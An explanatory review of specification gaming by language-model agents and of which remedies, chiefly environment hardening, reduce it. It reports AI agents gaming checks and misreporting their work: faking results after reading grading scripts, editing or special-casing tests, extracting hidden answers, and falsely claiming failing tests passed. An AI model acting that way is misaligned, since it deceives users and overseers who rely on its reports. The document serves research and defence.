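# Which Classical Remedies for Specification Gaming Work on Language-Model Agents

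## What specification gaming is and what the six remedies act on

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that scores well on a stated objective without doing what the objective's author intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about sixty cases when they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, engineers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

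Many papers use "reward hacking" to mean specification gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reserves the name for exploits aimed at a reward or a measuring mechanism and treats specification gaming as the wider phenomenon. The wider term, shortened here to "gaming", suits systems that may receive no reward while they work. An exploit is an action or plan that games a particular specification.

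Researchers developed the classical remedies mainly for systems that learn to game their specifications during training. Six of these remedies are reward shaping, environment hardening, impact penalties, KL regularization, quantilization and human preference feedback. A language-model agent, which works on a task by issuing commands to tools and reading the results, can also discover an exploit during a task, after its training has ended. A remedy that acts only during training may then have nothing to act on.

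### Specification, proxy score and true value

A specification is whatever states the task and how to judge success. Krakovna and colleagues use the term to cover the training environment as well as the reward. A specification need not contain a reward function. *Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025), for example, studies language models that exploit flaws in written instructions and scoring rubrics. A suite of software tests is also a specification.

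The grader is the program, model or person that applies the specification, and the number it produces is the proxy score. The true value is how much of what the author wanted actually got done. Usually nobody can measure that cheaply, which is why there is a proxy in the first place. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r⋆(x, y) for the true value of an output y given an input x, and r̃(x, y) for its proxy score. They call the difference the proxy gap:

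Δ(x, y) = r⋆(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

A gap causes harm only when the proxy ranks a worse output above a better one and some process searches for whatever ranks highest. A grader that marks every output 0.1 too high is harmless because it still puts the outputs in the right order. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the harmful case with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, so bleach use looks like a fair measure of its work. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

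### How training on a fixed reward produces gaming

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each context. For a boat in a video game, the context is the current screen and the actions are the controls. For a language model, the context is all the text so far and the actions are the pieces of text that could come next, including commands to tools. The model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities.

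Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function returns a number, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The designer's purpose affects this process only through the reward.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, which comes from a racing game called CoastRunners. Players understand the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect that goal, and trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It scored 20 percent higher on average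 than human players, even though its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

This behavior doesn't require a plan. A boat that steers more or less at random hits some targets by luck, and each hit makes the steering that preceded it more probable. Once the boat finds a circle that keeps earning reward, every lap makes circling more probable, and the reward contains no term that would discourage it. Amodei and colleagues remark that an agent with an easy route to high reward "won't be inclined to stop". In CoastRunners, circling scored higher than any normal completion of the course could, so the boat had no reason to stop.

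A later experiment repeats the boat race under better control. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of tiny worlds for testing safety problems, among them a boat race on a small grid, and gave each agent a visible reward while a hidden performance function recorded the true value. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these grids into text and trained language models on them. In the boat race their two larger models, of 7 and 14 billion weights, learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile. Visible reward settled at about +22 and the hidden score ended near 0, where a boat that completed its laps would have reached roughly +50. Before training, the same models scored near the floor and showed no such gap, so the updates produced the gaming. (The largest model's run stopped short of full convergence,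 for lack of budget.)

Unlike in CoastRunners, the exploit here earned almost the same visible reward, the one that drove the updates, as honest play. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps with no training on the task and earned a visible reward of about 24, close to what the back-and-forth loop earned. The models in training learned the loop because they found it immediately and never tried a full lap, and an update can only strengthen behavior the policy has tried. Repeated updates on a fixed reward can therefore produce gaming even when the exploit scores barely higher than the honest route, or no higher.

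### What changes once training ends

Run time, or inference time, is when a trained model is in use and its weights no longer change. A run, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results on one task. Thaman's experiments use a typical loop, in which the model receives a task, then issues commands and reads their output until it finishes or fifteen minutes have passed.

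The weights stay the same throughout the loop, but the context grows with every file the agent opens. The policy's action probabilities depend on the context, so an action that was very improbable at the start of a run can be the most likely one twenty steps later. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) describe gaming by deployed agents as a case where the user's request leaves part of the intention unstated, and the easiest plan that satisfies its literal wording is one the user would have refused. They regard this as the same defect as a badly specified training reward, because in both cases what someone specified differs from what that person meant.

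### The six remedies and three questions to ask of them

In reward shaping, the designer changes the reward by adding bonuses or penalties along the way, so that the learner gets guidance before the final outcome. Shaping can go wrong, as in CoastRunners, whose targets Krakovna and colleagues classify as a badly designed shaping reward.

An impact penalty also changes the reward, by subtracting an amount based on how much the agent has disturbed the world compared with a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. Amodei and colleagues proposed it to limit side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase as it crosses a room. They discussed reward hacking as a separate problem, so using the penalty against gaming extends it beyond its original purpose.

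Environment hardening changes the agent's environment but not its reward, for example by locking the test files or moving the grader to a machine the agent cannot reach.

Two of the remedies need a reference policy, a trusted model that is usually the one training started from. KL regularization limits how far the trained policy moves from the reference policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward during training. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats. Quantilization samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the reference policy's actions, instead of taking the action with the highest proxy score. With q = 0.1, it samples from the top tenth.

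Human preference feedback replaces a hand-written reward with one learned from people's judgements. People compare outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of such feedback might have kept the boat from going round in circles. But human evaluators can be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object, so that the evaluator thought it was grasping the object.

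Whether any of these remedies helps with a language-model agent depends on what the remedy acts on, whether that thing still exists when the weights are fixed, and what it assumes about the exploit.

The middle question is easy to answer for a locked file, which stays locked whether or not anyone is training the model, but harder for a reward. A test suite still returns a score at run time, but no algorithm uses that score to update the weights. The score can influence the agent only if the agent reads it, or reads about it, and reasons from there. A remedy that altered the training reward may have changed the weights, but experiments are needed to show how far that change governs behaviour in situations that training never contained.

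Hardening assumes that someone has thought of the loophole. An impact penalty assumes that the exploit changes more than honest work does, which is doubtful when the exploit is a one-line edit. Quantilization and KL regularization depend on a reference policy that rarely games the specification, and preference feedback depends on a judge who can tell a gamed result from a good one.

### A test suite with invented numbers

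Suppose an agent is told to make a program's failing test suite pass. The numbers that follow are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The reference policy makes 100 attempts. In 90 of them it honestly repairs part of the fault. Six tests in ten now pass, so the proxy score is 0.6, and the true value is also 0.6. In the other 10 it games the tests, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. All the tests pass, so the proxy score is 1.0, but the fault remains and the true value is 0. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the proxy gap is 0 for an honest attempt and −1.0 for a gamed one.

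Now suppose the agent reads the grading script before it starts to write. The script shows exactly what the grader does and does not check. Of 100 attempts made after reading it, 60 game the tests, even though reading the script does not change the model's weights. If each kind of attempt scores the same as before, the averages are as follows.

| Situation | Honest attempts | Gaming attempts | Average proxy score | Average true value |
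|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Agent that has read the grading script | 40 | 60 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

Someone who watched only the proxy score would see the agent improve by 0.20. The software has in fact become worse by 0.30.

Thaman recorded a similar case in a real run. The task was to build a machine-learning model in five steps and report its accuracy. The agent, running on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, read the script that checks submissions and found that it never loads the finished model. The agent then wrote plausible accuracy figures into the report, created an empty model file, and passed every automated check.

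Real cases are often less clear-cut than the invented example, in which an attempt is either honest or worthless. In another of Thaman's runs, an agent was supposed to extract identifiers from a large log but copied them from a file that belonged to the grader. The answer was right even though the method was an exploit, which is why Thaman scores correctness and exploitation separately.

### A learned habit and a newly found exploit

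When an agent games a test suite at run time, two quite different histories may lie behind it, and people often run them together.

A model that games a specification with users may be repeating a habit it learned when training rewarded some form of gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic, which attributes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to write code for particular test cases at least partly to rewards for doing so in training. In the *Countdown-Code* (2026) experiments, gaming learned in training carried over to domains the model had not seen.

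The agent may instead have found the exploit during the run, from what it read and reasoned, without any past training update that rewarded it. In an early example from *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), gpt-4o-mini never falsified a checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but did so in 2 percent of runs in which it could reflect on its earlier scores.

The record of a single run often fits both histories. When the agent reads the grading script and then writes code to match it, the script may have cued an old habit if training had rewarded that move; otherwise, the script supplied the idea. The figure of 60 in 100 is the same either way. An intermediate possibility is that training never rewarded this exploit but did instil a style of reasoning that tends to find exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who had no access to the training environments of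 the leading commercial models, could not determine how much of the gaming they measured came from reinforced exploits and how much from reasoning style.

This difference matters a lot when choosing a remedy. A better training reward can stop a habit from forming, because the habit came from that reward. It can help only indirectly against an exploit that first appears at run time, through any general restraint the model learned in training. Locking away the grading script would keep both agents from accessing it.

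## How an agent games a specification while its weights stay fixed

In-context gaming arises from what an agent reads and reasons about during a task, with no weight update. The agent usually explores its workspace first, then learns how the result will be graded, compares the honest route with the shortcut, and acts.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues recorded a run that shows most of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was working at a command line, in a folder that held some task files, a file for its answers and a script called reward.py. The user had said they would run the script later to check the work. One task was to summarise an article, but the article's file was empty. After discovering this, the agent opened reward.py and saw that the script checked only the format of each answer. It then made up a summary in the right format and submitted it.

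The agent could have skipped the task or reported the missing file, but what it read in the folder made a different action more likely. The script was one clue, and the prompt had already provided another by describing the check as loose.

An agent can't deliberately exploit a grader's weakness without some idea of what the grader accepts. On a set of coding tasks, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports visible gaming only in models that also showed measurable knowledge of how the evaluator works when probed directly. But a model can have that knowledge without using it, and the same experiments suggest that safety training partly suppresses the gaming while leaving the knowledge in place.

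### Why an agent takes the shortcut

It is harder to observe an agent comparing the two routes than to observe it reading a file. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) studied this comparison by giving seven agents tasks with both a shortcut and an honest route. The agents received tables of synthetic data and had to predict one column as accurately as possible. They could make repeated attempts to improve a public test score. In one task, the training and test data contain records from the same sources, as if the same users appeared in both. An agent can take the shortcut of looking up a user's earlier values instead of predicting new ones. This raises the public score but fails on a hidden test set, where all the users are new. The honest route is to learn a real pattern that the data also contain.

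Two language-model judges classed an average of 57.1 percent of runs as gaming. In the runs that both judges classed as gaming, six of the seven agents showed that they recognised the problem at least 88 percent of the time, for instance by naming the shortcut, so ignorance explains little of the gaming. A rule in the prompt against such shortcuts lowered the average rate by only about six percentage points.

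The relative difficulty of honest work and the shortcut seems to matter more. Across the three tasks, the rate fell from 70.7 percent with 100 rows of data to 47.9 percent with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a larger table makes the real pattern easier to fit, so honest work becomes more worthwhile. The rate did not fall in the lookup task, where the shortcut remained the easiest way to a high score however much data the agent had.

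One might expect gaming to be worst where no honest route exists, but the third task doesn't bear that out. Its labels are coin flips, which nobody can predict, and the judges found gaming in only 16.3 percent of runs. (The judges were lenient here. Many agents read the test labels along the way, and this counted as gaming only if the submitted solution made use of them.)

Repeated failure on a task that looks solvable may have a different effect. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write stories about everyday tasks, some going well and some going badly, but none involving cheating. They took the average difference between the two sets of activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, and called the resulting direction "task badness". This let them measure how far a model's activations pointed in that direction at each turn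 of a run.

They applied the measure to coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no program can legitimately pass. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test. In runs without tampering, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

The researchers then altered the activations while the model worked. On a task where the model normally cheated in 97 percent of runs, subtracting a moderate amount of task badness reduced the rate to 39 percent. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating, but for a bad reason, as the model kept reporting in 13 of 20 runs that failing tests had passed.

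This is good evidence that accumulated failure can push one model towards a shortcut within a single run, but it is weaker as a general explanation of cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not they ended in cheating. Even in Qwen, 73 percent of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level of task badness at which the other runs cheated.

### Feedback loops

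Researchers developed the idea that a model could game a score without training on it in 2024, in a simpler setting than a workspace full of files. A model produces something, receives a score or a comment, and revises. Each round adds the last attempt and its feedback to the context, so the model can move towards whatever scores well. The loop searches for high scores even though no algorithm adjusts the weights, and it will find the scorer's mistakes if the search leads to them.

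*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) gave the phenomenon its usual name. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets grew more toxic with each round. Toxicity was a side effect, separate from the engagement the loop was meant to raise. A different group, Pan, He and colleagues (2024), asked in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* whether the quality being optimized could itself get worse while its score improved.

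One experiment used 23 college application essays. A copy of a model acted as judge, scoring an essay against a rubric and suggesting changes, and another copy rewrote it, for five rounds. Human annotators then scored the essays against the same rubric, one at a time and without seeing the conversation. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which were falling by the last round.

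The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones seems to have come partly from the conversation the judge shared with the writer. When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored the same essays without that conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the judge and the writer could see different numbers of past rounds. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the effect, and the human scores for its essays recovered in later rounds. Both models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the effect's strength in current models.

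Later that year, McKee-Reid and colleagues tested the loop in a setting closer to agent work. Their model attempted a task with a command-line tool and then saw its reward. If the reward fell below a threshold, they prompted the model to reflect on how to do better, and it tried again with all its earlier attempts still in its context. The five tasks increased in seriousness, from flattering the user to rewriting the code that computes the reward.

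In the fourth task, gpt-4o-mini produced the falsified checklist mentioned earlier only when it could reflect. The extra attempts alone probably don't explain this. The model falsified no checklists in 10,000 separate attempts, which puts the chance per attempt below about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, at most 0.3 percent of runs of ten independent attempts would contain a falsified checklist, but 2 percent of the runs with reflection did. Something in the accumulated context made the exploit more likely. Stronger models found it in fewer rounds. The highest rate among the four models tested was 97 percent, although the figures for the two strongest, o1-preview and o1-mini, come from batches of only 32 runs.

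The design encourages this behaviour, because an honest attempt can't earn a high reward on these tasks and the model is repeatedly prompted to find a way to earn one. The 97 percent figure therefore shows what a model can be led to do in a persistent loop, and it would be much lower in ordinary use. Neither gpt-4o nor gpt-4o-mini rewrote its own reward code through reflection alone. After fine-tuning on successful attempts from the loop, gpt-4o-mini did so on rare occasions, in two of three repetitions of the experiment. An exploit that a model discovers in context can thus become habitual if it is used as training data.

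Coding agents now routinely run loops of this kind, with test results as the score. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose first program was correct. The model then got feedback from a faulty test and changed the program to pass it, and the new version failed most of the hidden, correct tests. Chen and colleagues count this as in-context reward hacking and report it in both open and proprietary models. It is a borderline case, since a programmer who trusts a wrong test isn't cheating. As in other reward hacking, though, the proxy score improves while the program gets worse for the user.

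The context of a run normally disappears when the run ends. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an exploit can outlive the run if someone saves the result in a shared prompt or memory. In one production system, an automatic prompt revision led the model to use a judge's preferred vocabulary, without any change to the weights. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

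### What reasoning training contributes

None of these loops explains why models are inclined to take shortcuts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues investigated whether this inclination comes from the reinforcement learning that turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. They built eight settings, five of which involve no coding.

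| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the link to a rating form more often from an angry customer than from a friendly one |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer for a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a new Slack assistant |
| Sales | Meeting a quota by logging an invalid sale |
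| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, on harder problems |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt describes as high-scoring |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a misaligned action that the prompt links to high reward |

In the customer service and email settings, a single run can't prove gaming, because an assistant may have an innocent reason to leave out a link. The researchers therefore compare two versions of the situation and count only the difference between them.

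A comparison of four pairs of models was meant to isolate the effect of training. In each pair, the second model was made by giving the first reasoning-focused reinforcement learning. The trained model gamed specifications more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. These increases are relative, so an exploit rate of 10 percent that rises by 170 percent becomes 27 percent. The smallest rise came from the OLMo pair, whose starting model was not a clean baseline because it had already learned from the written reasoning of two other reasoning models.

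The increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. All of the trained models had practised on coding and mathematics problems, and the difference is consistent with them having encountered similar exploits in training and carried them over. But some of the increase comes from the trained models being more capable. In the more complicated settings, such as data entry, the untrained models sometimes made too little progress to have a chance to game the specification.

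If reasoning itself led to exploits, longer reasoning should produce more of them, and it does, though weakly. All six models in this comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models also fit the trend poorly, since they gamed at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other level.

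So the experiment shows that reasoning training raises exploit rates, but not whether it does so by reinforcing particular exploits or by teaching a style of reasoning, the two sources that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not separate. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science questions, offers a conjecture about why even training problems without loopholes might have this effect. If the reward depends only on a correct final answer, guessing and checking always beats giving up, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation. A proper test would train two copies of one model, one on problems with loopholes and one on problems without, and compare how they behave on new tasks.

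### Gridworlds with and without training

Experiments with small models in simple worlds allow that sort of control but are less realistic. The boat race described earlier comes from a larger study by Çağatan and Zhao, who first tested four existing models on nine text gridworlds without training them on the task. In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present. The hidden score counts the violation whether or not the supervisor is there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible score and 13.39 on the hidden one. In a tomato-watering world, where the agent can interfere with its own observations so that every plant appears watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible score and 3.41 on the hidden one.

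This is gaming by the definition used here, but it does little to show whether the models were pursuing the score. The prompts showed them the grid and the available moves, but not the goal or the reward, so a model that crosses an unexplained tile may just be taking a shorter route.

Çağatan and Zhao tested this objection in the boat race by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, which raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. The reasoning version of the same model reached 48.42 without the instruction, and they conclude that an unclear task is not the main problem. That conclusion may be too confident, because one sentence of instruction closed just over half of the gap between the two models. Good hidden scores can also be misleading. In a world that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, the reasoning model scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for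 an object to collect and walked into it.

The training experiments provide stronger evidence because they compare the same model before and after training. In Absent Supervisor, Qwen2.5-14B began at −62.5 on both the visible and hidden scores. After reinforcement learning on the visible reward, it reached roughly +40 on the visible score and +25 on the hidden one. Direct optimization created this gap of about 15 points, although it also raised the hidden score a great deal from a very low start. GPT-5-mini showed almost exactly the same gap without any training on the grid.

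Prompts that encouraged the models in training to explore only delayed the exploit. Once a model found the shortcut, it kept using it, as it did in the boat race. A capable model goes straight for the nearest gain, which in these worlds is often the exploit. A capable model that has never seen the grid can therefore end up using the same exploit as a small model trained on it, but for different reasons.

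### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost to measurement

In June 2026, gaming at run time made one of the field's best-known measurements close to unusable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same standard agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

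METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

The spread is more than twentyfold, but the model need not have cheated on most tasks to produce it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so at this level the estimate can change greatly with how a handful of attempts are judged. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. Still, an evaluator who had missed the cheating would have reported a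 horizon of several working weeks for a model whose honest work supported a day or two.

### Disposition and opportunity

An agent games a task only if it finds an exploit and then uses it. As a rough model, the exploit rate is the probability of finding an exploit multiplied by the probability of using it once found. For example, if an agent finds an exploit in 80 percent of runs and uses it in half of those, its exploit rate is 40 percent. Halving either probability lowers the rate to 20 percent.

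The first probability depends largely on opportunity, which includes the files the agent can open, what the grader overlooks, and how many scored attempts the agent gets. The second depends on the agent's disposition to take a shortcut it can see. The two aren't fully independent, since a model inclined towards shortcuts will also look for them, but a remedy can change one without changing the other. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues lowered Qwen's cheating from 97 to 39 percent, the test files were as easy to edit as before. Locking those files would have stopped the editing without making the model less inclined to cheat.

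An agent's disposition to game also seems open to influence because it is a matter of degree. Prasad and colleagues found that the same agent gamed one version of a task but honestly solved another with the same structure.

A large advantage of working on disposition is that a restrained agent might leave alone even loopholes that nobody has noticed, if its restraint holds in new situations. Removing opportunities can't offer that. For example, METR hid the test suite for one of its tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol got information about it by packing an exploit into its intermediate submissions.

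## Hardening the environment

Hardening removes an exploit or blocks access to it without changing the model. It therefore works the same way whether the agent learned the exploit in training or worked it out during the current task, and it needs less adaptation for run time than the other five remedies. But someone must first know about the exploit, or at least the route to it.

### What designers change

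Where the grader runs matters most. If it runs outside the sandbox, the isolated computer environment where the agent works, the agent cannot read or edit it. The agent submits its work by writing to an output folder, and the grader reads only that folder.

Some files have to stay in the workspace because the agent needs them. The designer can make these read-only, or restore the originals before grading so that edits have no effect. Either measure stops an agent from passing by editing a test, but the agent can still read the test and write code that recognises it. Hidden tests prevent this too, because the agent never sees the inputs the grader will use.

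Long tasks also need protection at their intermediate steps. Suppose an agent has to clean a dataset, extract features from it and train a model on them. It could skip the cleaning and make up a file that looks like a cleaned dataset. To catch this, the grader can redo the cleaning and compare hashes, which are short strings computed from the contents of a file. A made-up file with the right columns but the wrong numbers will have a different hash. The designer can also plant a random code, different in every run, that must reappear in each later file.

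Finally, the grader can parse answers strictly and fail closed, giving no credit if any required part is missing or invalid, or if the grader crashes. A lenient grader might give credit for incomplete work by filling in a missing number with a default value or skipping a check that it can't run.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman tested these measures on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The Reward Hacking Benchmark has four families of tasks, each with six steps, and every task can be solved honestly. In the data pipeline family, the agent cleans event logs, trains a model on them and evaluates it. In log forensics, it traces a fault through a service log and writes a script to repair the damage. The other two families are speeding up a program without breaking it and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. An agent can attempt each step separately or work through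 a chain of up to seven, in which later steps need the files that earlier ones produced.

Thaman modelled the ordinary version of the environment on common practice in public benchmarks. The workspace contains the script that checks submissions and some files related to grading. Thaman used fixed rules to search the log of each run for exploits. Of the exploits found, 31 percent involved faked or skipped steps and 24 percent involved leaked information. The rest included tampering with evaluation code and writing answers to suit a weak parser. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, all borderline, and no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs. The rates are still lower bounds, because a new kind of exploit might not match any of the rules.

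| Model | Task success (%) | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
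| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The two DeepSeek models allow the closest comparison because they share an architecture and pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). The gap was at least 11.7 percentage points in every task family.

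Thaman calls this an observational comparison, because the two models differ in everything that followed pretraining. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning, but it also wasn't trained on the example answers, which may have taught V3 to carry out a task's steps as written. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from reinforcement learning and how much from the missing examples. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, from 0.9 percent for GPT-4o to 11.8 percent for o3, but they differ in more ways than the DeepSeek pair does.

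Exploit rates also rose with chain length. They were low for one or two steps, grew moderately up to four, and jumped to an average of 8.1 percent at five. Thaman attributes the jump to a difference in what the agent can check. It can verify its own work in the first four steps, but the grader judges the fifth on data or conditions that the agent can't see. If that is right, hidden checks deprive the agent of a way to confirm that its honest work is good enough, which may make it more likely to fake the result. The evidence is thin, though, because each model attempted only five chains of each length, so 8.1 percent amounts to about five chains out of 65.

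### How much hardening helped

With all four of Thaman's defences in place, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Each defence also had some effect when used alone.

| Environment | Exploit rate (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5 | |
| Random codes or file names in intermediate files | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| Verification of each step | 4.4 | 32.3 |
| Grading files removed from the agent's view | 4.1 | 36.9 |
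| Grader outside the sandbox, protected files, strict parsing | 3.8 | 41.5 |
| All four | 0.8 | 87.7 |

The four defences appear to block mostly different exploits. If each blocked its share independently of the others, together they would leave an exploit rate of about 1.3 percent, but the observed rate is 0.8 percent. A designer who adopts only the best defence therefore gives up more than half of the benefit.

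Success hardly changed, falling from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, a difference well within chance. The grader works out the correct results independently, so an agent can't score a success by fooling the checking script, but it can by copying a correct answer. Success would have fallen by 5.7 points if every exploit that hardening removed had produced a correct answer and every one of those agents had failed without it. Most of those agents therefore either found an honest solution or had been failing anyway. In the log task described earlier, o3 copied identifiers from the grader's file, but solved the task honestly once that file was gone.

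These results are strong for such simple measures, but there are two reasons for caution. The plain average of the 13 models' exploit rates on standard tasks is 4.6 percent, and Thaman doesn't explain why the hardening comparison starts from 6.5 percent. More importantly, the defences and the detection rules cover the same six categories of exploit. An exploit outside those categories could have evaded both, so the 0.8 percent rate in the hardened environment includes only recognised exploits.

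### When honest work gets harder

Thaman also made a hard variant of each step, with two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard variants, compared with 12 on the standard versions. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including the two that had never used an exploit on the standard versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 1.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.2 percent.

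Neither of those two rises is statistically significant alone. Thaman gives an upper confidence bound of 1.3 percent for the two zero rates, which corresponds to roughly 280 scored attempts per model. If the hard tasks had a similar number, 1.8 percent would be about five exploits. Even if difficulty made no difference, all five would fall in the same group one time in 16, slightly above the usual significance threshold of one in 20. For Opus, with about three exploits, this would happen one time in four.

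The evidence for a real effect comes from all 13 models taken together. If each model were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would move in the same direction about once in 4,000 times. The models aren't fully independent, since they attempted the same tasks and several share a developer, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Difficulty may not have been the only cause. Thaman reports that the available exploits stayed the same, but the hard variants also contained more decoys, which may have suggested shortcuts to some agents. Still, the result agrees with Prasad and colleagues' finding that agents gamed less when the honest route became easier. It also means that designers shouldn't leave a loophole open just because current models ignore it, since those models may exploit it when the honest work gets harder.

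### Hidden tests and locked tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, compared two ways of protecting tests and found that the safer one made honest work harder. They altered the tests in established coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2 for a certain input, while the altered test requires 3. They told agents in the prompt to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. An agent can pass only by breaking the instructions, so the pass rate is a cheating rate. When agents could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of 349 altered software tasks.

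Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, because an agent can't satisfy a false test it has never seen, except by luck or by writing a program loose enough to accept almost any answer. The agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes.

Making the tests read-only restored the honest performance and worked well against agents that cheat mainly by editing tests. Editing accounted for more than 79 percent of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the contradictory tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, most of which read-only tests do not prevent. They wrote code for particular test cases, created objects that count as equal to anything, or counted a test's calls to a function so that the function could return a different answer the next time.

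A monitor would have to catch any cheating that a lock doesn't prevent, and that is difficult on large tasks. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in transcripts of the multi-file tasks, and the two models detected 42 to 65 percent of it.

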